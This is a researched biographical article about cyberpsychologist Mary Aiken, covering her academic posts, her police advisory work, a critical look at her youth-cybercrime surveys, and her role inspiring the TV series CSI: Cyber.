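# Mary Aiken: forensic cyberpsychologist, academic and online-safety adviser

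## Training and academic posts

Mary Aiken is an Irish cyberpsychologist who studies how technology changes human behaviour, particularly crime. She holds professorships at Capitol Technology University in Maryland and at the University of East London (UEL). She has advised the police agencies Europol and INTERPOL, wrote the popular book *The Cyber Effect* (2016), and was the model for the lead character in the American television series *CSI: Cyber*. She became an academic late, after years in marketing. Many accounts of her career are biographies from employers, publishers and speakers' agencies, which mostly agree on her titles but are vague about dates and which university awarded which degree.

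### The field

Cyberpsychology is the study of how technology affects human behaviour. Aiken specialises in forensic cyberpsychology, the branch that studies criminal, deviant and abnormal behaviour online. She defined both fields in nearly these words in *Master of Research (M.Res.) in Cyberpsychology* (2021), a Capitol Technology University interview about a new degree in her department.

She draws on the online disinhibition effect, people's tendency to say and do things online that they would not do face to face. In The Irish Times' *World of difference between real life and online conduct*, from November 2012, she used it to explain cyberbullying, saying that anonymity and disinhibition can lead both teenagers and adults into conduct they would never consider in the real world. This explanation attributes cyberbullying more to the online setting than to the bully's character, which fits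 her hope, in the same article, that research would lead to more human-friendly technology.

Aiken describes the psychologist John Suler as an acknowledged founder of the discipline. She told Ella Rhodes (2021), in *Cybersecurity does not protect what it is to be human online*, that she came across his work in the late 1990s and that he later worked with her and mentored her. The relationship evidently lasted, as *Dr. Mary Aiken Research & Publications*, on her website, includes a foreword she wrote for a book of his in 2016.

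### From marketing to a doctorate

Aiken first studied psychology in the 1980s. Her Capitol Technology University staff profile, *Dr. Mary Aiken*, lists a BA in psychology and classics and a diploma in forensic psychology, but not where or when she earned them. She then went into marketing, where she specialised in consumer behavioural profiling, the study of how buyers behave and what they are likely to do next. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that made her a fellow, says in its biography, *Mary Aiken*, that she was a senior vice president and European board member of an American public company. Champions Speakers, a speakers' agency, names the company as Equity Marketing Inc. in its own *Mary Aiken*.

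In the mid-1990s, a colleague of Aiken's was developing a chatbot called Jabberwacky. She calls it one of the world's first, although ELIZA, which usually gets that credit, dates from 1966. Jabberwacky was the first AI she had encountered. She has said that it captivated her, and that nothing in her training had equipped her to understand how such inventions would affect people. She read about the subject, found Suler's work, resigned and went back to university.

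Aiken's 2021 account compresses events that were years apart. The Wilson Center dates her full-time return to academia to 2007, roughly a decade after the chatbot. In a 2015 Forensic Focus interview, *Mary Aiken, Cyberpsychologist, RSCI*, she gave a different but compatible explanation of what drew her to cybercrime. She did not mention the chatbot, and said she had always been interested in forensic psychology and immediately saw what cyberpsychology could add to it.

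Her MSc in cyberpsychology almost certainly came from the Institute of Art, Design and Technology (IADT) in Dún Laoghaire, near Dublin, although Capitol's profile doesn't name the university. IADT runs a master's in the subject. An undated speaker biography, Magnetic Media's *Dr. Mary Aiken*, credits her with IADT's academic excellence prize and with a postgraduate research prize from the Psychological Society of Ireland in 2011. By November 2012, The Irish Times was referring to research she had already done at IADT. The degree therefore dates from between 2007 and 2012, probably near the end of that span.

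It is less clear where Aiken earned her PhD in forensic cyberpsychology. In February 2014, the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland (RCSI, 2014) described her doctoral research, on what it called cyber behavioural analysis, as under way "at RCSI". Magnetic Media also says she finished the doctorate there. But in her own publication list, she links a 2015 study to Middlesex University in London. The study, which she marks as a restricted law enforcement publication, is a content analysis of indecent images that minors make of themselves. In a content analysis, the researcher sorts material into categories by fixed rules.

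The restricted study appears to be Aiken's doctoral thesis. Its title has the form of a thesis title and begins with the exact name of her doctoral subject. Its topic also matches RCSI's description of the preliminary results she presented to INTERPOL's specialists on crimes against children in October 2014, under the heading of cyber behavioural analysis. She probably did the research in Dublin, and Middlesex probably awarded the degree in 2015 or very early in 2016, since a panel line-up of 10 March 2016, which she reproduces in her list of talks, already has her as Dr. However, she also worked at Middlesex as a lecturer and research fellow, so the university's name on the study could reflect that job instead. An entry in Middlesex's register of degrees would settle the question. If the study is the thesis, outside researchers cannot judge the main piece of work behind her doctorate while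 it remains restricted.

### Cyberchondria

Much of Aiken's early published research was about health, though she also co-wrote a 2011 report for INTERPOL on child abuse material online. At IADT she began working on cyberchondria, health anxiety that online searching causes or worsens, which others had already identified. In *Prognoses for diagnoses*, Aiken and Kirwan (2012) reviewed journal research from 2000 to 2011, relying heavily on a 2009 study by White and Horvitz. They found that people gained knowledge, support and reassurance from medical searching, but concluded that anxiety was also a likely result, and that patients who arrived with a "Google stack" of search results were changing the relationship between doctor and patient.

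In explaining cyberchondria, Aiken stressed escalation. Someone with a headache searches for "headache", then "migraine", then "brain tumour". She told The Irish Times that a person who reads only about headaches does not have cyberchondria, but someone who goes on to morbid material and becomes anxious may have it. She thought search engines made this worse, because pages about the worst case rise in the rankings when enough people look at them, and the next person with a headache finds them sooner. Her research at IADT had found that curiosity was a big driver of health searches, so many of these people may not have been especially worried when they started.

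*The Age of Cyberchondria* (Aiken, Kirwan and colleagues, 2012), a longer review in RCSI's student medical journal, covered similar material and recommended a large study of how common the condition was, which neither review could establish.

Later researchers have defined cyberchondria more narrowly. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (2026) defines it as excessive or repeated searching that increases distress and persists despite the harm it does. The paper cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety, which means they share about 40% of their variance and are closely related but distinct. The correlation doesn't establish how much searching causes anxiety and how much it results from it. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, includes cyberchondria as a diagnosis,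 as *The Doctor Is In(ternet)* (2022) notes. Aiken returned to the subject in 2022 with a chapter on cyberchondria, the coronavirus and cybercrime.

### The RCSI CyberPsychology Research Centre

By 2012 Aiken was working at RCSI's Institute of Leadership. In October 2013 the college opened a CyberPsychology Research Centre inside the institute, with her as director. RCSI announced that the centre would first study child safety online, cyberbullying, and the use of technology in human trafficking, and would also look at how technology affects leadership. Aiken said she wanted it to become a global leader in research where psychology and technology meet.

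For a new centre, it had a long list of partners, which included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Harvard, Columbia, INTERPOL, the Irish Garda Síochána, London's Metropolitan Police, the Los Angeles Police Department and the Australian Federal Police. RCSI did not explain what each had agreed to do, but the police links had some substance. INTERPOL's assistant director Michael Moran, who had written a report with Aiken in 2011, spoke at the launch. According to a 2014 Irish Times profile, *Irish psychologist leading the charge against cybercrime*, the centre was taking part in a two-year project on new police strategies for protecting children online.

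It is unclear how many people worked there. RCSI's announcement names Aiken, then a research fellow, and Ciarán O'Boyle, the head of the institute and one of her co-authors on cyberchondria. C. Mc Mahon, C. Haughton and C. Cheevers were recurring co-authors in 2014 and 2015, writing with her on online privacy, research methods and the effect of devices on small children, but co-authorship alone does not show which of them RCSI employed.

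The centre lasted two years. Business Post's *Mary Aiken's CyberPsychology Research Centre is leaving Ireland* reported that Aiken announced the move at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Dublin where she spoke on 3 and 4 November 2015. The centre would probably go to the United States. She said it had "led the world" in its area. In a statement the same month, however, RCSI (2015) said that cyberpsychology would no longer be a core research focus. After a strategic review, the college had decided to concentrate on mostly medical themes, such as cancer, respiratory disease and biomaterials, with €25 million of extra investment. It promised an "orderly wind down", praised Aiken's leadership of the field and offered to support a transfer to an institution with more expertise in cyberpsychology.

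So RCSI was giving up the subject, whatever Aiken planned to do next, and the centre seems much more likely to have closed than moved elsewhere. Her biographies from the following period, including Penguin Random House's *Mary Aiken*, call her director of a "CyberPsychology Research Network" but name no host university. Later ones omit the network and list the RCSI directorship as a past post.

### "Professor" in 2015

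Journalists often called her Professor Aiken during those years. The Independent did so in its coverage of *CSI: Cyber*, and Forensic Focus introduced her as "Professor and Director" at the RCSI centre, as if RCSI had given her both titles. RCSI calls her a research fellow and director in its own announcements.

Aiken told Forensic Focus that she was "Distinguished Professor of the Practice" in cyber analytics at the Asia-Pacific Institute for Resilience and Sustainability, which Swansea University in Wales and Hawaii Pacific University ran jointly. Her title came from this post and not from a chair at RCSI. Universities generally use "professor of the practice" for people whose standing comes from professional experience rather than a conventional research career, and holders need not have a doctorate. This is why newspapers could correctly call her a professor at about the time she was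 finishing her PhD.

### Later university posts

After RCSI she held posts at two universities at the same time. She was adjunct associate professor at University College Dublin's (UCD) Geary Institute for Public Policy, which means she was attached to the university but not on its regular staff. Capitol's profile omits the word "adjunct". At Middlesex she lectured in criminology and held a research fellowship in the School of Law. A biography from the bank Standard Chartered, dated 2 September 2019, lists both appointments as current and does not mention UEL.

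She became Professor of Forensic Cyberpsychology at UEL within the next 22 months, as an announcement of 25 June 2021 gives her that title. The University of East London's *UEL cyber crime experts give joint inaugural lecture* (2021) records that she gave the lecture that July with Julia Davidson, the criminologist who directed UEL's Institute for Connected Communities. They had worked together before, and Aiken's entry in the university's research repository, *Prof Mary Aiken*, lists two reports from 2016 with both their names on them, one of which Middlesex published. Most of Aiken's research at UEL has also been with Davidson. She kept a connection with UCD for a while, and the University of East London's *UEL professor honoured with Freedom of the City of Dublin* (2022) still described her as an adjunct professor there in May 2022.

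In June 2021, Paladin Capital Group (2021), an investment firm that Aiken advises, announced her appointment to a second chair, as head of the new Department of Cyberpsychology at Capitol Technology University. Capitol is a small specialist institution in Laurel, Maryland, though Aiken's biographies usually call it "Washington D.C.'s premier STEM University". She has said that Diane Janosek, a friend at the National Security Agency, introduced her to the university.

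The department teaches online and mostly through research. Its first degree, a Master of Research, opened in autumn 2021 with 30 credits in five courses, according to Capitol Technology University's *Faculty Profile*. It suits people who want to try research before committing to a doctorate, or who already do research but lack a master's. The department also offers a PhD. Aiken said that no other university in the world could offer both degrees online, which may well be true, though neither she nor Capitol cites any survey of other universities. By June 2024 the programmes also covered forensic cyberpsychology and human factors. Capitol Technology University's *Cyberpsychology Chair Dr. Mary Aiken Visits Capitol Tech* names a recent doctoral graduate, Marshall S. Rich, who published a paper with Aiken that year on predicting cyber threats.

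Her honours include a place in the Infosecurity Europe Hall of Fame (2017), the Freedom of the City of Dublin (2022) and an honorary doctorate from the University Politehnica of Bucharest. *Dr Mary Aiken*, on her website, calls the doctorate a "second PhD" and dates it to 2019, while Capitol dates it to 2020.

### Roles in late 2026

The most recent account of her posts, Paladin Capital Group's *Mary Aiken, PhD* as it stood on 24 November 2026, lists two university chairs. The universities' slightly older pages match this.

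| Post | Status | Latest dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professor and Chair, Department of Cyberpsychology, Capitol Technology University | Current | Paladin Capital Group, November 2026; Capitol Technology University, June 2026 |
| Professor of Forensic Cyberpsychology, University of East London | Current | Paladin Capital Group, November 2026; University of East London, July 2025 |
| Adjunct professor, University College Dublin | Probably ended | Last dated as current by University of East London, May 2022 |
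| Global Fellow, Wilson Center | Ended | *Welcome to the website of Dr Mary Aiken*, on Mary Aiken's website, January 2026; Paladin Capital Group, November 2026 |

The only real conflict between sources is over whether Aiken still holds her Wilson Center fellowship. Capitol's profile still listed it as current in June 2026, and so does the Wilson Center's own biography. But that biography also lists her at UCD and Middlesex and describes *The Cyber Effect* as her recent book, so it can't have been revised for years. Aiken is the person most likely to know, and she was calling the fellowship a former one by January 2026.

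## Research and advice for INTERPOL and Europol

Aiken has worked with international police bodies since 2011, mostly by writing reports, giving talks and sitting on expert groups. As of November 2026, Paladin Capital Group lists her as a member of INTERPOL's Global Cybercrime Expert Group and of Europol's Advisory Group on Research and Development. The firm credits her with research and training workshops for police agencies, but not with any investigations.

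Outside academics who advise INTERPOL and Europol brief officers, suggest research and write papers that an agency may publish. They don't investigate crimes. The agencies themselves mainly support national police forces, which open the cases and make the arrests. It is unclear from Aiken's biographies who appoints the members of either group or for how long, and neither agency seems to publish a membership list.

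### INTERPOL

Mary Aiken wrote the earliest police report listed in her *Research & Publications* for INTERPOL in 2011, with Michael Moran and M. J. Berry. It covered the psychology of online sexual offending against children, and she presented it in Lyon that September to INTERPOL's Specialist Group on Crimes against Children. She spoke to the group again in June 2012, about "self-generated content", and in October 2014, in Bermuda, about how young people's behaviour escalates online. Over those three years her subject moved from people who offend against children to the behaviour of minors themselves, which was also the topic of her restricted 2015 study.

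Moran was her main link to INTERPOL. When RCSI opened its research centre in 2013, he said police agencies around the world welcomed it as a resource for policy, training and response, according to Childwatch's *New research centre to focus on trafficking, child safety and cyberbullying* (2013). Moran was Aiken's co-author, so his endorsement was not an independent assessment. Her publication list includes a paper in preparation with Moran and Julia Davidson on using chatbots to deter young offenders.

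### The White House forum

In April 2013 Aiken spoke at the Obama administration's Forum to Combat Human Trafficking. RCSI reported at the time that she presented with Steve Chan, a network scientist at MIT and the Harvard Kennedy School, as part of an academic team from RCSI, MIT and Harvard. The team had formed after the White House science office and the Council on Women and Girls convened a meeting on technology and trafficking in Washington in July 2012. Judging by its title, the talk was about using large data sets to study images on online classified sites. Aiken described the team's proposals as concepts for potential solutions.

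Later biographies describe a bigger role. Paladin Capital Group, for example, writes that she "co-led a White House research project" on technology and trafficking. No US government document seems to settle whether this is accurate. "Co-led" is defensible, since RCSI names only two presenters, although Chan is listed first. "White House research project" is harder to defend, because RCSI describes a forum to which a university team brought proposals, not research that the White House commissioned or ran. Aiken and Chan published a paper on trafficking in 2015, and the trafficking work also led Aiken to television.

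### Europol's academic network

The *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2014), the first edition of the main report by Europol's European Cybercrime Centre (EC3), has an appendix on cyberpsychology. Aiken lists a contribution to the report with C. Mc Mahon, which is almost certainly this appendix.

EC3 then set up an Academic Advisory Network to focus on forward-looking research and advise on the social side of cybercrime. Mary Aiken's *Latest News* lists ten outside experts at the first meeting, including Aiken, Davidson, Chan and the Cardiff professor Michael Levi. Two EC3 officials also attended, including Philipp Amann, who later wrote two reports with Aiken. The meeting was probably in April 2015, when Aiken gave the network an introduction to forensic cyberpsychology.

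Her current Europol title is less certain. The best evidence for the EC3 role is Europol's author note to *The Cyber Blue Line*, by Aiken and Amann (2021), which lists her as a member of EC3's Academic Advisory Board. A biography from May 2026 still described her as an academic adviser to EC3, but Paladin's page, archived that November, lists only the research and development group. She may have belonged to both, or the newer group may have replaced the older one. The research and development group is the better guess for late 2026 because the evidence is more recent, though it comes from a firm she works with and not from Europol.

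### Youth Pathways into Cybercrime

In *Youth Pathways into Cybercrime* (2016), Aiken, Davidson and Amann tried to trace how a curious, technically able teenager becomes a cybercriminal. Europol commissioned the report, according to the University of East London's entry for it in a national research assessment (*Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime*, 2016). Paladin published it, according to Middlesex University's record (*Youth pathways into cybercrime*).

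The team reviewed recent literature, considered case studies and interviewed ten professionals, five with a behavioural science perspective and five from computer science and cybersecurity. They described young hackers as bright, curious about technology and often socially isolated, but well connected to similar teenagers online. A typical pathway began with minor illegal acts. Online friends treated these as normal and rewarded harder ones with status, which could matter more than money, particularly to someone with little self-esteem offline.

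One of the two case studies shows how little skill a beginner needs. "Luke", the teenage son of economic migrants, learned from Russian-language forums about a free program that tries long lists of known usernames and passwords on a website. It often worked because people reuse simple passwords. Each forum he broke into gave him a new database of logins to add to his list. Eventually a forum administrator noticed, and the police caught him.

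The report draws on criminology, developmental psychology, neurobiology and cyberpsychology to explain this pattern, including Aiken's idea of "online syndication". She argues that delinquents could once associate only with people who lived nearby, but the internet lets them find each other, justify what they do and help each other do it. The report presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

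The recommendations are mostly about diversion. They include competitions, work placements, mentoring by former hackers, training for parents and teachers, and a visible police presence online. The team also wanted a "Technology Quotient" test to identify talented children early.

The biggest weakness is that the researchers interviewed no young hackers. They acknowledge this, saying access was too difficult in the time they had. Professionals mostly meet young people who get caught or are referred to them, so the bright, isolated boy may be typical of those cases and not of young hackers in general. Some of the findings also have very little evidence behind them. For instance, the researchers cite only one interview for the claim that young hackers have high IQs.

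Aiken later helped to fill the gap. In *Pathways to Criminal Hacking*, Martineau, Spiridon and Aiken (2024) connected hackers' lived experiences with existing theories. They found that overcoming a challenge, feeling elite and controlling the machine encouraged young people to continue hacking, which supports what the professionals had said about challenge and status.

### The CC-DRIVER survey

CC-DRIVER, an EU-funded project on the human and technical causes of cybercrime, produced far more data. It ran for three years, ending in 2023, with about €5 million in funding. Aiken told Rhodes that she was co-lead investigator. Davidson was lead author on its youth survey of 7,974 people aged 16 to 19, conducted between June and August 2021.

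A research agency recruited the respondents from its survey panels. It aimed for 1,000 each from the UK, France, Spain, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Romania, and another 1,000 from Sweden and Norway combined, split evenly by age and sex. While the survey was under way, Aiken described it to Rhodes as a "stratified sample" in eight EU countries. The published design is a quota sample in nine countries, two of them outside the EU.

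In a stratified random sample, researchers divide the population into groups and draw people at random from each. In a quota sample, they accept whoever is available until each group is full. A quota sample can have the right mix of ages and sexes and still be unrepresentative, for example if teenagers who join survey panels spend more time online than other teenagers.

The survey covered 20 behaviours over the previous year. The University of East London gave these rates in December 2022:

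| Approximate rate | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Tracking or trolling someone |
| 1 in 5 | Sexting; using illegal gambling markets; sharing violent material |
| 1 in 7 | Sending spam; sending sexual images of oneself |
| 1 in 8 | Money muling (moving criminals' money through one's own account); harassment |
| 1 in 10 | Hacking; hate speech; cyberbullying |
| 1 in 11 | Phishing; fraud; identity theft; sharing intimate images without consent; racist or xenophobic speech |
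| 1 in 13 | Sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) |

Davidson, Aiken and colleagues (2022) reported in *European Youth Cybercrime, Online Harm and Online Risk Taking* that 47.76% of survey respondents, or 3,808 people, had engaged in criminal behaviour. The university's headline, "Two thirds of European youth involved in cybercrime", was wrong because it used the 69% who had done at least one of the survey's 20 behaviours, some of which are risky but not necessarily criminal.

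Even the lower figure may include acts that were legal where the respondent lived, because it covers anything that "could be considered a criminal offence in a jurisdiction". Hate speech laws differ between countries, and whether a money mule has committed a crime can depend on what they knew. The figure also counts someone who did one of these things once the same as someone who did several every week. So the survey doesn't show that half of these teenagers had broken their own country's law, let alone that half were cybercriminals in the ordinary sense.

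Wording probably matters a lot too. About 1 in 10 reported hacking in the main results, but when half the sample answered a separate set of questions about hacking, 16.34% said they had done it. The gap may be because the second question didn't limit answers to a particular period and its introduction explicitly included getting into someone's social media account. Most of the 16.34% had hacked only "rarely", and about 2% of the sample did it often or very often.

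Self-reports can understate or overstate offending. Some people hide offences, though anonymity makes this less likely. Others answer a half-hour questionnaire carelessly or claim offences as a joke. This second group matters more for rare acts, because if 90% of people have never committed fraud, most random errors will wrongly count someone as a fraudster. The researchers used a captcha and cookies to stop bots and repeat entries, but describe no check for careless answers.

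The same problem could affect the finding Aiken emphasised most, that 11 of the behaviours, from hacking to sextortion, form a closely related cluster. She concluded that governments and police should stop treating cybercrimes as separate categories. Real offenders may well commit several kinds of offence, but respondents who tick "yes" to everything would also produce a cluster. The survey's ten questions about offline deviance have a reliability score of 0.96, which implies an average correlation of about 0.7 between quite different kinds of misbehaviour, high enough to make careless answering worth checking. If the cluster is real, it is a good reason for police units to share information, but a weaker reason to rewrite the law, since fraud and hate speech harm people in different ways.

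Other research makes a high overall rate plausible. VU Amsterdam reported that just over half of 892 Dutch ICT students aged 15 to 25 had recently committed a cyber offence. This is only a rough comparison, because ICT students have more skill and opportunity than most.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the survey, but the researchers themselves have acknowledged the limits of self-report and suggested repeating the work with a smaller random sample to see whether the results generalise. Until someone does, the survey is decent evidence that minor online offending is common among teenagers, but poor evidence for an exact rate or for comparing countries. Spain's 75% and the UK's 58%, both on the broader measure, could partly reflect who joined the panels and how willing they were to admit what they had done.

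Aiken and Davidson briefed EC3 on the results in 2022, and Aiken took part in an INTERPOL workshop on the project that April. She still used the 47.76% figure in a 2026 article on AI-enabled crime. Davidson and Farr's 2026 book, *Pathways into and out of Youth Cybercrime*, draws on the research.

### Predicting who will hack

The 2016 report had recommended testing whether the theory of planned behaviour explains hacking. Aiken, Davidson and colleagues did this with the CC-DRIVER data in *Intention to Hack?* (2024). The theory, which Icek Ajzen proposed in 1985, treats a person's intention to do something as the best predictor of whether they will do it. Intention depends on their attitude to the act, "subjective norms" (whether they think people close to them would approve) and "perceived behavioural control" (whether they feel able to do it). Perceived control can also affect behaviour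 directly.

The researchers added age, sex, risk-seeking, offline deviant behaviour and "toxic" disinhibition (the hostile or rule-breaking form of the online disinhibition effect). They then used a structural equation model to estimate all these relationships together from the answers of the 3,985 people who had received the hacking questions. They left out the few who did not identify as male or female.

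The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients. A value of 0.3 means someone one standard deviation higher on that factor scores 0.3 standard deviations higher on the outcome, other things being equal. Positive values mean more hacking, and a dash means the researchers reported no direct effect.

| Factor | Effect on intention | Effect on reported hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to hack | – | 0.43 |
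| Belief that parents would approve | 0.32 | – |
| Confidence in one's ability to hack | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Favourable attitude to hacking | 0.15 | – |
| Being male | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Belief that friends would approve | 0.13 | – |
| Deviant behaviour offline | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Age | Not significant | 0.07 |
| Risk-seeking | Not significant | Not significant |
| Toxic online disinhibition | Not significant | Not significant |

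Altogether the model accounted for 38.8% of the variation in intention and 33.6% of the variation in hacking.

The result for disinhibition is awkward for Aiken, who had used the idea to explain cyberbullying and, in 2016, to help explain youth hacking. Toxic disinhibition was associated with more favourable attitudes, more confidence and more perceived approval, so it could still matter indirectly. But it added no predictive power once the model included those factors, which the researchers acknowledge they had not expected.

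The professionals in the 2016 interviews had described online friends as central, but perceived parental approval had more than twice the effect of friends' approval. The researchers conclude that educating parents could be particularly effective. I'd treat that as a hypothesis to test, because they measured what teenagers believed their parents thought and didn't ask the parents.

A more serious problem is that the survey took place only once and compared people's current intentions with hacking they had already done. A teenager who has hacked and enjoyed it will probably intend to do it again, so past hacking could partly explain the strong link between intention and behaviour. The researchers rightly recommend following the same people over time. They also regret leaving out former Soviet satellite countries, although Romania was one of the nine countries surveyed.

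### The Cyber Blue Line

The 2016 interviewees had also wanted young police officers to patrol forums and chatrooms on a kind of "cyber beat". Aiken returned to this idea with Amann in *The Cyber Blue Line*, which Europol published on 25 June 2021, according to eucrim's *Policing in Cyberspace*. The short position paper has a foreword by Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, and no new data. Its title adapts "thin blue line", an expression for the police as a small force holding back disorder.

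Aiken and Amann note that police have repeatedly adapted to new conditions, for example by using cars once criminals did. Online, criminals can now buy tools and services they lack the skill to make, borders complicate investigations, and police resources are limited. Aiken and Amann therefore want to extend community policing to the internet. Their model is Estonia, which in 2011 set up a group of "web constables" who answer the public's questions online and give cybersecurity advice. The two also think companies that profit from cyberspace should arguably help pay for its safety, and note that merchants financed London's river police in 1798.

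Aiken and Amann raise the privacy objection themselves, accepting that encryption is essential to digital democracies and that facial recognition, predictive profiling and similar tools pose difficult questions about civil liberties. They argue that privacy, security and a healthy technology industry should be balanced, with none taking priority. But they also complain that criminals' use of encryption impedes investigations and that some online spaces have become "warrant proof".

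Aiken and Amann are least convincing on anonymity, which they call "in reality an invention of the Internet" and not a fundamental right. Anonymous speech is much older than the internet. The Federalist Papers argued for the US constitution under a pseudonym in the 1780s. Also, a named constable who answers questions looks like community policing, but an officer who quietly reads and records what people write in a forum looks like surveillance. Aiken and Amann don't set out rules to keep the two apart, or offer evidence that Estonia's constables reduce crime. They do present the paper as the start of a debate, and they put most of its harder points as questions.

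Europol has kept working on the idea, and in July 2025 its Innovation Lab published a concept paper recommending that police keep a permanent presence in online communities, eucrim reported. It is unclear how much Aiken and Amann influenced this recommendation. Four years after their paper, online community policing was often still at an early stage or absent, and many forces were unsure of its purpose.

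## CSI: Cyber and The Cyber Effect

In *The CSI:Cyber effect*, Aiken (2015) traced the television series *CSI: Cyber* to her research on human trafficking, which first brought her to the entertainment industry's attention. CBS, the American network behind the *CSI* crime dramas, invited her to Los Angeles, where a 15-minute interview with executives turned into a two-hour discussion, and she was then invited to become a producer. She had given the Irish Independent a similar account in 2014, which CSI Files quoted in *'CSI: Cyber' Introduces Viewers To Cyberpsychology*. In that account, CBS also introduced her to Jerry Bruckheimer's production company and to the team behind the original series, Carol Mendelsohn, Ann Donahue and Anthony Zuiker.

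Aiken says the show grew out of these meetings. The lead character probably did, but the idea of a drama about cybercrime was older. Zuiker had developed *Cyber Crimes* for CBS in 2009, but the network did not take it up. In January 2015 he told reporters that his team had seen cybercrime coming five years earlier, according to TheWrap's *'CSI: Cyber' EPs, Cast Discuss 'Relevance' of Their Show* (2015). He also said they had deliberately set the show in cyberspace instead of a fourth city.

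When CBS announced its plan in February 2014, Aiken already had some television experience. RCSI noted that month that she had been an expert, writer and researcher on *Crime in Mind*, an Irish series from 2011 and 2012 that applied forensic psychology to unsolved cases.

### Avery Ryan

The profession of the lead character, Special Agent Avery Ryan, is based on Aiken's. Patricia Arquette played Ryan as a psychologist who studies how criminals behave online to catch them. Most other details about the character are invented. Ryan runs the FBI's cybercrime division and recruits convicted hackers, who work for her instead of going to prison. According to Assignment X's *Patricia Arquette Jerry Bruckheimer on CSI Cyber exclusive interview* (2015), she was in private practice until a hacker exposed her patients' files and drove one patient to suicide. She has also lost a daughter.

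Aiken's biographies mention no FBI job or clinical practice, and she has advised police forces but not investigated crimes for them. Ryan was already "Dr" in her first episode, in April 2014, when Aiken was still working on her doctorate. Arquette told Assignment X that the role was "based on a real woman". Peachey (2015), in The Independent's *CSI: Forensic cyberpsychologist inspires new series focusing on cyber crime*, more accurately called the character "loosely based" on Aiken.

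### Her work as a producer

Aiken told Forensic Focus that she was "very involved in the creative process", and Harris's *Meet the Irish woman who inspired the new CSI show* quotes her as saying she went to Los Angeles to help the writers. None of the 31 episodes credits her as a writer, and she seems to have contributed ideas, explanations and real cases rather than scripts.

At one of her first meetings with the team, she drew an iceberg on a whiteboard to explain the "deep web", the part of the internet that search engines do not index. The tip stood for the roughly 1% of content that she said people could find on the surface. A version of the sketch later appeared in an episode. The image is memorable but potentially misleading, because most of the deep web is mundane content such as email inboxes and company databases, and criminal markets occupy only a small part of it.

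Another episode used graphics to explain geographic profiling, in which investigators use the places and times of crimes to estimate where the offender probably lives. Aiken said that a 40-second clip of the sequence drew more than a quarter of a million views on YouTube. She also recorded short videos called "The Takeaway" about each of the first eight episodes, and CSI Files collected them in *Aiken Offers 'The Takeaway' From 'CSI:Cyber', Plus Tweets & Interviews*.

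In the first regular episode, a gang hacks baby monitors, auctions the infants online and kidnaps them to order. In 2013 Marc Gilbert, a father in Houston, had heard a stranger shouting obscenities at his two-year-old daughter through her baby monitor, which the man had hacked. Aiken told NPR, in WFAE's *Cyberpsychologist* (2015), that the episode's story came from a real crime like this one. The real crime involved hacking but no auction or kidnappings. Aiken added that about eight weeks after filming ended, hackers put live footage from a couple of thousand webcams on Russian websites, including pictures of babies asleep in their cots.

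### Audience and cancellation

CBS introduced Ryan in "Kitty", an episode of the original *CSI*, on 30 April 2014. *CSI: Cyber* ran for 31 episodes from 4 March 2015 to 13 March 2016. Its average American audience fell from 10.77 million in the first season to 8.50 million in the second, and CBS cancelled it in May 2016.

Those averages evidently include people who watched later, because no episode drew 10.77 million viewers on the night it aired. The first came closest, with 10.46 million, and the audience had fallen to 6.68 million by the end of that season. But the series had a wide reach abroad. Broadcasters in 171 countries showed "Kitty" simultaneously in March 2015, setting a Guinness World Record that *Game of Thrones* broke within weeks.

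### Complaints about accuracy

Television critics gave the first season a lukewarm reception, with only 34% of 32 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes positive. The A.V. Club wrote in *CSI: Cyber offers the internet as a murder weapon* that the show scared viewers by relying on their ignorance of the technology they use every day, with a baby monitor, a roller coaster or a ride-sharing app as the threat in each episode. Gizmodo enjoyed the series as unintentional comedy in *(Almost) All of CSI:Cyber's Cringeworthy Tech Buzzwords in One Video*.

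Hector Monsegur, a security specialist and former member of the hacking collective Anonymous, thought the baby-monitor premise realistic but the investigation absurd. In *Ex-Anonymous hacker Sabu reviews 'CSI: Cyber'*, he pointed out that the team seems to treat Linux, an ordinary operating system, as an infection. A character also claims that jealous husbands can buy Flame, sophisticated spyware aimed at Middle Eastern countries, for $40. Later, an analyst guesses a password of more than 20 characters on his first try.

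The password scene may be less silly than Monsegur made it sound. Grigsby explained in *CSI: Cyber Is More Cyber Hype We Don't Need* that the criminals had tattooed the password on their ringleader's body. Tripwire's *The CSI Effect Cyber* found less technical nonsense than its author had expected, and praised the agents for putting seized devices in Faraday bags, which block signals, as real investigators should.

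Monsegur also called the show an "infomercial" for Aiken's field and dismissed behavioural analytics and social engineering as pseudoscience. He was wrong about social engineering, a common criminal technique that involves deceiving people, rather than breaking software, to obtain money, data or access. His criticism is stronger as a complaint about television, where a psychologist can read a suspect in minutes and never has to show how often she gets it wrong.

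Alex Grigsby, who worked on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, worried more about the effect on politics. People are far more likely to encounter phishing, fraud or ransomware than a gang that sells babies, and he feared that viewers would press politicians and police to deal with the wrong threats. He estimated the first episode's audience at almost four million, but the official figure was more than twice that, so by his reasoning the problem was larger than he thought.

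Some readers of the technology site Slashdot, commenting on a post about the show, objected that its agents obtain phone records and track mobile phones without anyone mentioning a warrant. This matters more than a mistake about Linux, because viewers can dismiss bad computer code but may not notice that a legal safeguard is missing. Aiken later wrote about the civil liberties questions that online policing raises.

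### The case for "edutainment"

Aiken answered that the series could teach people about online safety while entertaining them, which she and Zuiker both called "edutainment". She told NPR that she wanted to make people think about security, not "to induce paranoia", and compared good television to a roller coaster. Asked at a security conference in 2016 whether the show was accurate, Zuiker replied "It's show business", according to eWeek's *'CSI: Cyber': Mostly Show Biz With Some Lessons* (2016). He said the police and other agencies he consulted had asked him to pass on a few simple messages, including to use complex passwords and update software regularly.

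Aiken also had support from members of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. In an article called "Why CSI: Cyber Matters", they argued that such shows could educate the public and inspire future security professionals. The passage Aiken quotes begins "Done correctly", an important condition given what critics said the show got wrong. A Slashdot post (hypercard, 2015, *Why CSI: Cyber Matters*) reports another of the article's arguments, that one cast member, Shad Moss, had more Twitter followers than the thousand leading security professionals. As readers pointed out, Moss was already famous as the rapper Bow Wow, so his following is poor evidence of interest in security.

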